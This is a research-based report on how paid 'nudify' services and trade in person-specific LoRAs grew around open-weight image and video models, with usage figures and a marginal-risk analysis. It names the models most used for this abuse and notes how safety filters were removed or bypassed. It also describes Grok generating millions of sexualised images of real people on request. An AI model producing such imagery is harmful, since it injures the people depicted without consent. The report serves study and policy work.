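# How illicit markets form around open-weight generative models

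## Nudify services, open-weight models and what makes a market illicit

A nudify service is a website, app or chat bot that takes an ordinary photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude image or sexual video of them. The person has usually not agreed and may never find out. Researchers call the result synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII). The services charge money, advertise and compete with one another. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), they typically build on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. In this trade, the misuse of published AI models has already grown into a business that outsiders can observe and roughly measure.

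To use a nudify service, a customer needs one photograph and no skill. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of these websites screen by screen in July 2024. On 18 of them, the customer uploads a picture, and a model predicts what the body under the clothes might look like and redraws the picture to match. Of the other two, one put the uploaded face onto somebody else's body, and one passed the photograph to a human "expert" who used AI tools. Nine sites also offered to show the person in a sexual act. Five sold their best-paying customers an API, which lets other software use the service automatically. Four let visitors start making images without an account, and six never asked visitors their age. The team uploaded no photographs because it considered this unethical, so these findings describe what the sites advertised,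 and the study did not test the quality of the results.

Video is now a standard part of what nudify services offer. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Patane (2026) includes video in the definition of what these services make. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found tools that advertise full-length pornographic videos made from a script the customer supplies.

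### Weights, variants and LoRAs

An image model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a picture. Its weights are the numbers, up to billions of them, that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, a computer processes a huge number of example pictures and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output resembles the examples. Running the model means generating a new picture without changing the weights, which takes far less computing power than training. Most of the recent models in this trade are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains.

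A base model is a general-purpose model as its developer released it. Its training images may well have included nudity. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists several "general-purpose" image collections, including LAION-5B, in which researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or worse. If the developer publishes a base model's weights, it becomes an open-weight model, which much of the reporting loosely calls "open source". Anyone can then run it and alter it, including its safeguards, without the developer's knowledge. A closed model stays on the developer's own machines, where the developer can refuse a request or block an account, although these controls have also failed, most publicly with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

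A model variant is a base model that someone has trained further for a narrower purpose. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a lighter method that produces a small add-on file, also called a LoRA, to steer the base model towards one person, body or style. A handful of photographs is enough to make one. People exchange variants and LoRAs on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that since late 2022 researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models that reproduce the likeness of real people, most of them on sites of this sort. Nudify services are hosted services, which run a model on their own computers for customers who lack the hardware or skill to do it themselves.

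### What makes a market illicit

The economic sociology paper *In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011) defines a market as the regular, voluntary exchange of goods or services for money under competition. A market is illegal when the product, its exchange, or the way it is made or sold breaks the law. The state does not protect traders' property rights in such a market or set quality standards, and it may prosecute the people who trade there. A customer cheated by an illegal nudify site therefore has, in practice, nobody to complain to.

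On this view, illegality depends on the legislation in a given place and time, not on the software itself. Three situations need to be distinguished.

In a banned-product market, such as the market for illegal drugs, the law forbids the product itself, whatever the buyer intends to do with it. Other sellers offer a product that is legal to make and own, but for an unlawful use. The offence then lies in what the buyer does with the product, and the seller's liability tends to depend on what the seller knew or advertised. A third kind of sale crosses a border and is legal in the seller's country but criminal in the buyer's. Police in the buyer's country cannot easily reach the operator, whose local police have no offence to charge.

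Beckert and Wehinger put banned products in a separate class from lawful things that nobody may sell (human organs, in most countries), stolen or forged goods, and goods whose production breaks the rules. A lawful product sold for an unlawful use doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes. They also observe that what counts as an illegal market differs between jurisdictions and over time, so a cross-border sale may be legal at one end and illegal at the other. "Illicit" is a convenient word for all three cases because it covers trade that breaks the law at either end of the sale, as well as trade that sellers aim at a forbidden use.

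A nudify service meets the definition of a market, but its legal class is less stable. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in the United Kingdom to create, or request the creation of, a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, which clearly covers the customer. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to provide the tool. In under three months, the same website went from a product sold for an unlawful use to a banned product, even though the service itself had not changed. On 1 April, four weeks before the Act passed, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open 163 of the 181 sites on its list from Britain. Any of them that operates from a country without such a ban now makes a cross-border sale whenever a British customer pays. American law is even less consistent. Ding and colleagues reviewed federal law and 63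 state laws and found that several states criminalise the creation of such images without clearly or consistently defining who in the chain, from model developer to customer, is the "creator".

Nudify services seem to be marketed for undressing other people, although an operator could reply that adults may undress pictures of themselves, or of partners who agree. Half of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined stated in their terms that the customer needs the subject's consent, and seven displayed that condition before making an image. But 19 of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and the marketing that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected refers to "any woman" and to "ex-girlfriends".

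A general photo editor without safeguards is harder to classify. Its maker may sell it for fashion pictures, while a stranger's article recommends it among the best apps for undressing people. Beckert and Wehinger point out that most illegal market activity happens within legal markets. The editor fits this description, because some customers commit offences with it while the market for photo editors stays lawful. The judgement should change once the seller courts the misuse, for instance by advertising against the word "undress" or charging extra for the feature. Patane uses a similar test, counting a service only if it explicitly advertises synthetic NCII or if there is high confidence that it offers to make it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted any site on which its analysts could confirm a function for making sexualised images, a broader group that included editors, video generators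 and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards.

A LoRA of a real person that someone uploads for free falls outside the definition because no money changes hands, whatever the legal status of the file or the pictures people make with it. A paid service can still use it as an input. A LoRA becomes merchandise when someone charges to make it. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance-work site Fiverr, identified 593 offers of AI-enabled sexual content. Some sellers offered to train sexually explicit LoRAs and other models to order, a service that earlier research had not documented. Of the sexual offers, 87.6% broke Fiverr's policies, but breaking a website's policies is not a crime. Many of the sellers cater to people who publish on OnlyFans and similar platforms, so some buyers may be ordering models of themselves, and the freelance trade is probably only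 partly illicit.

### From face swaps to a web trade

Fake nude images made with face-swap software circulated before a market for them formed. In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of such images of famous women with software then developed by independent programmers. Ding and colleagues recount that the early tools took considerable expertise and gave uneven results, so people who wanted to use them gathered in forums to help one another. The best-known forum, on Reddit, drew more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, a dedicated site that hosted videos and offered technical help.

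With DeepNude, an app that appeared in 2019, people no longer needed expertise to turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. The app had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women.

The supply of models changed three years later, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 22 August 2022. *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (Open Future, 2022) records that the company published the code and the weights, and that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. OpenAI kept its similar model, DALL-E, to itself, whereas Stability AI had "released the whole thing", as Willison wrote a week after the launch in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

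A measurable trade existed within about a year. Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, an earlier Graphika report, described a shift from custom work on niche forums to an automated online business, and named the growing capability and accessibility of open-source diffusion models as the main cause. Better image quality was part of the reason. Lakatos told Bloomberg that earlier deepfakes were often blurry (Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*). *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, also attributes a dramatic expansion to diffusion models. The timing supports this explanation, but it is still an analyst's judgement, and there is no comparison case in which the weights stayed private.

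Graphika's count of 2023 and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's of 2026 are the two figures that people most often set side by side.

| | Lakatos, for Graphika | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2023 | Monthly average, December 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sites | 34 | 181, of which 21 had no traffic data |
| Unique visitors a month | Over 24 million | Over 40.1 million |
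| What counted | Providers of "undressing" images | Any site offering to make sexualised images or videos from an uploaded photograph, including face-swap tools and editors without safeguards |
| Origin of traffic figures | Similarweb estimates | Similarweb estimates |

The fivefold growth in sites and two-thirds growth in audience implied by these figures are both unreliable. Graphika did not publish how it chose its 34 providers, whereas the institute searched three search engines and social media posts and then followed links from site to site, which turns up small sites that a shorter search would miss. The average number of monthly visitors per site, about 700,000 in 2023 and about 250,000 for sites with data in 2026, is consistent with the institute having found more small sites. The audience totals are also likely to be sums over sites, in which case a person who tries three services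 is counted three times.

A third count shows how much the totals depend on which sites are included. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading nudify sites in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list received 161 million visits between December and February, or roughly 54 million a month. The institute's broader definition probably explains most of the gap, since two months of growth can hardly account for it. The counts support an estimate of tens of millions of visitors a month in both 2023 and 2026, but it is uncertain how much the audience grew in between, and not every visitor becomes a customer.

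### Who is harmed

Politicians and celebrities are the most visible targets. Ding and colleagues report that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a US advocacy group, found tens of thousands of AI-made intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. They also describe psychological, financial and reputational harm to victims, and a chilling effect as women withdraw from online life. By 2023 the targets included people with no public profile. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Murphy that high school and college students were among those involved.

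The most recent American figures on teenagers come from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 minors in November and December 2025 and asked the 657 who were 13 or older about deepfake nudes. Of these, 4% reported that someone had made such an image of them, 7% that they had seen one of another minor, and 2% that they had made one of somebody else. Another 13% were unsure whether they had seen one, which is one reason Thorn thinks under-reporting is likely. The 4% also leaves out victims who don't know that an image of them exists.

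An earlier survey, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), found that 6% of teenagers were direct victims and 10% knew one. The newer figure of 4% is weak evidence of a decline. It comes from 657 teenagers recruited through opt-in panels, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. In the newer survey, 5% of boys and only 2% of girls reported being victims, the reverse of what the services' marketing would suggest, but this gap is also weak evidence because it rests on about two dozen respondents.

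The largest estimate comes from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), which draws on household surveys in 11 countries, each designed to be nationally representative of children aged 12 to 17. At least 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, and in some of the countries the share reached 1 in 25. This equals Thorn's 4%, but Thorn asked whether it had ever happened, so the rate in those countries is, if anything, higher than Thorn's. Both organisations counted images from any AI tool, and how many came from a nudify service is unknown.

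## How a published model becomes a paid service

A company can train an image model without ever dealing with the people who sell fake nudes made with it. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) map the stages between developer and seller for open-weight video models. Developers publish the weights, and model-sharing sites store and distribute them. Other people download a base model and upload variants of it, which nudify services and other applications then run for customers. In their map, anyone can also download a variant, alter it again and upload the new version, and a person with enough skill and a suitable computer can skip the service and run a model at home. Image models follow the same route. For both kinds, the chain starts one step earlier, with the pictures that the developer trains on.

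### Training data and developers

A base model learns to generate naked bodies from training images that contain them. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models, the 1.x series, on LAION-5B, a March 2022 index of roughly five billion captioned web images, some of them sexual. In December 2023 a researcher reported that the index also contained illegal imagery, and its maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained several generations of models on the original, and people still use some of those models.

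Stability AI's releases are also the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of training data. The company used an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It did not say how it had treated such images for SDXL, released in July 2023, but Kamachee and colleagues infer that it included them again. On Civitai, they counted 37,075 variants tagged as adult content for the 1.x series, 186 for 2.x and 19,015 for SDXL.

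Version 2.x attracted few variants of any kind, so the fall to 186 adult variants is less informative than it looks. The researchers report that the ratio of adult to other variants was 0.49 for the 1.x series and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies about 76,000 ordinary variants of the older series and fewer than 1,000 of the newer one. Adult variants therefore fell by a factor of about 200 and ordinary ones by about 80. The filter may have caused both declines, since one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the new model because it could not produce sexual content. But users also found it poor at imitating celebrities and artists, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may have contributed.

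The Chinese company Alibaba says in a single sentence of its technical report on Wan, its video model, that it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Wan nevertheless became the leading open-weight model for sexual video. Either the filter was weak or people restored the missing ability by training the model further, which *From Celebrities to Anyone* confirms is possible. Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Filtering probably makes misuse take more work, because somebody has to restore the ability, but that person can then upload the result for everyone else.

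A few developers supply the most expensive part of the product, the general ability to make convincing pictures. In October 2025 Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten families, counting all versions and derivatives of one developer's named model as a single family. Five had licences that prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery. None of the developers reported testing how their model behaved after further training on sexual material. The licences offer little protection because developers have no practical way to enforce them on downloaded copies. Developers earn no fee from free downloads, and none of the studies that trace this chain estimates what they gain indirectly.

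### Model-sharing sites

A model-sharing site makes models easy to find and use. Alongside the files, it typically offers sample pictures, recommended settings and guides by other users.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight of these sites for text-to-image models whose descriptions advertised a use that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, about 76% of which offered sexual or nude content. Civitai and an archive that indexes models from other sites accounted for 79% of the total. The researchers counted each version and copy separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller, and 41% of the listings had copies on more than one site. They excluded models built only for editing images or making videos, which nudify services presumably need most. The study is therefore better evidence of how concentrated distribution is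 than of how many models are available to nudify services.

By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It had raised more than $5 million in venture funding, some of it from Andreessen Horowitz. The site sells a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 units to the dollar, which users can spend there or give to one another. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs through the site in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its income came from likenesses of real people, which it banned in May 2025.

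Hugging Face is a much more general site, with over 1.2 million models, and it played a smaller part in this supply before the ban. At the end of 2024, fewer than 200 of the more widely used Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Hugging Face reproduced an identifiable person, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai.

### The people who modify models

Those two figures come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which also assembled a larger collection of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. These 34,439 models, four-fifths of them LoRAs, had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The figure of nearly 35,000 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and others repeat comes from this count. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a similar result from a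 survey of 221,304 models and add-ons on Civitai, about 15% of which targeted real people.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled a smaller set of about 2,000 likeness models by hand, and 96% of these depicted women. "Celebrity" was a loose term, since one person in the larger collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the team's Civitai sample reproduced an identifiable person.

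The 34,439 figure is a count of likenesses that people could misuse, not of sexual models, and the share that people did misuse is unknown. Ding and colleagues describe a majority of the models as sexual, but uploaders had tagged only 14.5% as "sexy" and well under 1% as "nude" or "nsfw". The tags surely miss many sexual models, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had good reason not to announce them. A user can also combine an innocuous likeness LoRA with a variant that draws nudity.

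Most likeness models earned their makers almost nothing. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 uploaders, about half of whom had contributed a single model, while one had contributed 975. Tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

Civitai also let users post paid requests, called bounties. A user described the desired result, usually attached example pictures, and offered Buzz for the best entry. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, of which 84% had ended in an award. Users most often requested LoRAs (2,984 requests), followed by images (1,475). About 48% of the requests were for adult content, which on Civitai includes some graphic violence as well as nudity. The adult requests paid $6.00 on average and the rest paid $5.30. Users transferred about $27,000 in total through the marketplace, although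 comments under the requests suggest that some people also paid outside the system.

Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, and 289 of those concerned women. Only 24 of the 323 openly asked for adult content. As with the tags, this number may be low because the site prohibited such requests and users avoided stating them. It may equally be low because many users wanted a likeness for some harmless purpose. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

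Modifiers can find better-paid work off the site. Wang and colleagues found some who used the description of a free model to direct people to paid versions, sets of pictures or custom training. One campaign covered 668 listings on three sites and promoted a commission service with 914 completed orders. Another used deepfake and pornographic models to advertise a service for running social media accounts in bulk. In these cases the free model is an advertisement and the money comes from custom work, as it does for Fiverr sellers who train LoRAs for clients. It seems that many modifiers just give their work away and a small number use it to find customers.

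### Why a LoRA is worth more than an image

The buyer who posts a bounty gets a LoRA, a small set of numbers that modifies an existing image model. Much of an image model consists of large matrices, or grids of numbers. Ordinary further training may adjust every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then runs with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 *B* and an 8 by 1,000 *A* together hold only 16,000.

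*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that ordinary consumer hardware is enough to train a LoRA. Many of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read mentioned as few as 20 pictures of the person depicted.

Anyone who has an image of a person and wants another pose has to have another image made. A LoRA can produce any number of new images, in any setting the user describes, and each one takes only computing time. Users can also combine several LoRAs, such as one for a person and one for a style. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so a tool that one user commissions for six dollars can reach everyone who visits the site. Users downloaded each model in the Hawkins collection about 430 times on average. Ghosh and colleagues also distinguish between images and LoRAs, and conclude from the number of LoRA requests that many users wanted tools they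 could reuse and pass on.

A LoRA works only with a base model whose matrices have matching shapes, which in practice means the model family it was trained for. A large library of LoRAs therefore gives users a reason to stay with an old base model. This may help explain why old models were still circulating on 4chan in early 2026. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 4,216 working links to variants and LoRAs from one 4chan board and from guides posted there. SDXL, by then more than two years old, was the base model for 36% of them, and the newer Flux for 30%.

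A nudify service probably doesn't depend mainly on LoRAs of particular people. Its customer typically has one photograph of somebody who is not famous, and the service has to return a picture quickly and cheaply. A LoRA for a type of body or a sexual act is more useful because the operator can apply it to every photograph. Both kinds circulate. Of the models behind the 4chan links, 1,451 had openly sexual descriptions. Of these, 864 reproduced a specific person and 587 covered a scene or a type of person. The person-specific models seem to matter most for images of celebrities. SDXL, for which people have made many celebrity LoRAs, accounted for 36% of the board's wholly generated images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people.

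A general LoRA is close to ideal for an operator because someone else bears the one-time cost of making it, and the operator can then charge thousands of customers for pictures made with it.

### Hosted services and their customers

The service adds convenience, advertising and a way to pay. Its operator doesn't need to own the computers that run the model. Wang and colleagues identified two companies that offered access to 3,930 of the listed models through an API. They also found 1,102 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that incorporated such models, although these ranged from research tools to sexual chat programs, and few may have involved nudification.

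Mainstream technology companies also support the services. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. These companies provide the same tools to millions of lawful websites.

By the available estimates, most of the money in the chain arrives at this stage and goes to whoever sells access, while hardly any flows back to the people who built the models. Ding and colleagues also relay Indicator's estimate that the nudify trade is worth over $36 million. Tips and bounties on Civitai totaled less than $30,000, and the bounties covered all kinds of content. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the first is an outside estimate of a whole trade and the second comes from one site's records, but a gap of more than a thousandfold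 is too large for those differences to explain.

It is much less certain which models the services run. Their websites mention generative AI but don't name a model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects nudify applications to the models behind them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says the services typically build on Stable Diffusion and Flux, which is plausible because these models are cheap and adaptable. For most of the market, however, this is still an inference, and some services may use closed models or older software.

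### Which base models dominate

Researchers don't have records from the services, so they have studied the images and videos that people post. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 items of synthetic NCII on the 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, about a third of them videos. The team ran them through a commercial detector that estimates whether a picture is AI-made and ranks the models most likely to have produced it. They attributed each image to the top-ranked model. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and used the majority result.

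The Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, accounted for 42.4% of the images, and Flux for 15.3%. The videos were more concentrated, with 66.5% attributed to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, another open-weight model.

The image shares cover only the 13,539 fully synthetic pictures. They leave out another 2,363 in which AI had redrawn the clothed parts of a real photograph, because the detector could not reliably attribute them. Most nudify services offer this kind of redrawing. The board's members also mostly make images for one another without charge, and may prefer different tools than commercial operators do. About two-fifths of the attributed images came from models outside the Stable Diffusion and Flux families. The study is good evidence that open-weight models are the main source of this material on one large forum, but only indirect evidence about the paid trade.

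Kamachee and colleagues counted how often people mentioned or used each of the ten video model families. They searched for the models' names on Reddit, in three general forums about AI images and three sexual ones. On Civitai and an archive of its models, they compared the number of results with the adult filter on and off. They also counted the videos on Civitai that users had labelled with each model. The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, with its share of the non-sexual results in brackets.

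| Video model | Reddit search results | Model search results on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |
| Other six families | 8% (41%) | 9% (24%) | Under 0.1% (under 0.1%) |

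A model whose first number exceeds its second is disproportionately popular for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues put the first four models in this group, but only Wan has a higher first number in all three columns. The size of Wan's imbalance is uncertain, because the Reddit figures in the table imply a ratio of about 2.5, while a footnote comparing Wan with Grok gives 1.39. Much of Wan's lead in sexual video in the last column also reflects its lead in video generally, since it accounted for nine-tenths of the ordinary clips as well.

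The researchers did not look for synthetic NCII in any of these searches. They considered it ethically and legally hazardous to seek out, and much of it circulates in private. They therefore assumed that people use the same models for sexual content about real people without consent as they do for sexual content in general. The flaw in this assumption is that sexual AI video also includes cartoons, invented characters and performers who have agreed to appear. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with cartoons, and report that none of the ten models seemed to specialise in them.

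The 4chan study partly tests this assumption, because it examined the abusive material itself. It confirms Wan's lead but not the prominence of Stable Video Diffusion, which had the largest share of the sexual results on Reddit but must have produced fewer of the 4chan videos than Hunyuan, a distant second. Search results accumulate over the years and include posts that merely discuss a model, so an older model can look more important than it is. The proxy seems good enough to identify the leading model but unreliable for the models below it.

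### Few suppliers, many sellers

The number of actors grows along the chain, though not steadily. Two families of image model and two of video model account for most of the synthetic NCII that anyone has attributed to a model. A handful of sharing sites distribute nearly all the public variants, and two of them hosted 79% of the listings that Wang and colleagues found. Civitai alone had at least 2,804 modifiers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list of 181 sites gives a rough count of sellers, although one operator may run several sites. These sites draw tens of millions of visitors a month.

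Kamachee and colleagues call the developers and sharing sites the critical bottlenecks of the chain. A developer has the most influence before release, while it is still choosing the training data and safeguards, and cannot recall the weights afterwards. A sharing site can remove a file at any time, but users may already have copied it elsewhere. By contrast, the market hardly depends on any one seller, and sellers rely on models that they did not make and could not easily replace with their own.

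## Whether the market would exist without open weights

Nudify services rely on models that other people made and published, but that doesn't show how much of the trade is due to open weights. People who blame open weights may be making any of three claims. The first is that open weights were sufficient, so a market in fake nudes was bound to follow once a good image model was free to download. The second is that they were necessary, so no such market would exist without them. The third is only that they made the trade cheaper and harder to stop. One counterexample can refute the second claim, but testing the third requires a comparison with whatever people would have used instead.

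### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls the result of this comparison marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. The definition has two baselines, and the added risk can differ greatly between them. A downloadable undressing model adds a lot of risk compared with Photoshop, but perhaps little compared with a closed chatbot that undresses people on request.

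*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for a full assessment: specifying the threat, working out the risk that would exist without open models, working out the defences that would exist without them, presenting evidence of the marginal risk (the risk open models add), judging how hard that risk is to defend against, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk for most of them.

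Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) names intimate imagery as a harm that researchers have documented comparatively well. An accompanying post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, refers to "vast amounts" of such imagery made with open models. This is evidence of total harm, but the marginal harm of open weights depends on how many of the same images people would have made with other tools.

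NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a US government report on open weights, concludes that open models increase the marginal risk from non-consensual intimate imagery over both baselines, because of the volume and speed of production they allow. It gives no count to support this and acknowledges that precise estimates are hard to produce. It also includes a counterexample, the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, which came from a closed model.

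### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The best historical evidence that the market depends on open weights comes from two image models released four months apart. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept its weights private. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked prompts containing explicit terms or celebrities' names, and checked finished pictures before showing them. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got some sexual pictures past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of anyone using DALL-E 2 at scale to make synthetic NCII of particular people.

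Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual output. The filter ran on users' computers, so they could switch it off. Variants of this first series, 1.x, later became effective tools for making synthetic NCII.

Early misuse of open-weight image models concentrated on celebrities. People with only a few photographs online became practical targets after further tools were developed, which counts against the claim that open weights were sufficient for the market to form. In September 2022, a training method called DreamBooth made it possible to teach a model somebody's appearance from three to five pictures. Other people adapted inpainting, in which a model redraws one region of a photograph, and built interfaces that needed no programming. Open weights let outsiders do this work without asking Stability AI, but somebody still had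 to do it, and then somebody had to build a business around the result.

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.x differed in their safeguards as well as in access to their weights, so comparing them cannot by itself show which difference mattered. Misuse of Stable Diffusion was also easier to observe, because it left variants and forum posts that anyone could count, whereas OpenAI holds the records of what people asked DALL-E 2 to do.

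Stable Diffusion 2.0 helps with the first problem because it was open, but Stability AI had filtered its training data. Users complained on Reddit, and one called the model heavily censored. Sexual images made with the 2.x series are scarce, and so are sexual variants of it. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms, they got 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

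On this evidence, publishing the weights does not by itself produce a popular tool for sexual images. The size of the filter's effect is much less certain, because people made so little of any kind with 2.x. The users who complained also still had the 1.x models on their computers, where Stability AI could not withdraw them, so they had no need to restore the missing ability to 2.0. The episode is therefore good evidence that people avoid a filtered model when an unfiltered one of similar quality is free, but it is little help in predicting what they would do if every available model were filtered. It also does not suggest that people made fewer sexual images overall.

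### Tools that came earlier

Fake nudes were on sale before any of these models existed. DeepNude and face-swap software were already in use, and people on the MrDeepFakes forum took payment for custom videos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites academic research that found the site hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The videos' makers relied mainly on face-swap tools. A market of some kind could therefore exist without diffusion models, so the claim of necessity is false in its strict form.

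The market was narrower before 2022. Kamachee and colleagues describe the methods then available as slow, inflexible and uneven in realism, or else dependent on skill. Photoshop took time and experience. Generative models often produced obvious fakes, and the more accessible ones still required technical knowledge. A seller with these tools could take commissions, mostly for pictures of celebrities, but would have struggled to serve a customer who had only one photograph of a classmate.

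DeepNude is harder to fit into this account because it already worked from one photograph and needed no skill. Undressing is a narrow task, and Stanford HAI's brief points out that image models take far less computing power to train than the large models that some licensing proposals would cover. A small company might have improved on DeepNude with its own model, without Stability AI's. But it and each of its competitors would have had to pay for training data, engineers and computers. That suggests the market would have had fewer sellers and higher prices, though nobody has tested this.

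The older tools also relied partly on open publication. Many were free software, and GitHub hosted both DeepFaceLab, a leading face-swap program, and copies of DeepNude. Sellers managed without large general-purpose models, but they might not have managed without free code.

### Grok

xAI keeps Grok's weights private. In December 2025 the company added image editing to the version of Grok built into X. Users could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction, and the chatbot would publicly post the altered picture. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

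The widely repeated estimate of 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The group applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, which gave 3,002,712, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

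Sampling error for a random sample of this size is less than one percentage point, or roughly 30,000 images. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The centre counted a picture as sexualised if it showed somebody in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The total therefore covers more than nudes, and it may include invented people as well as real ones.

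Conger and colleagues made a narrower estimate for the *New York Times*. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexual images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Kamachee and colleagues cite another count, which peaked at 7,751 sexualised images an hour. That peak is below even the average of about 11,000 an hour implied by the 3 million estimate, so the analysts were clearly counting different things. Even the lowest of these figures shows that production on this scale did not require an open model.

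On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. About a week later it announced that the Grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private when Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January.

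Requests fell steeply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most dated from roughly the two weeks up to 11 January, with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Because the surge had ended before the wider ban began, the paywall and fading publicity probably caused part of the decline.

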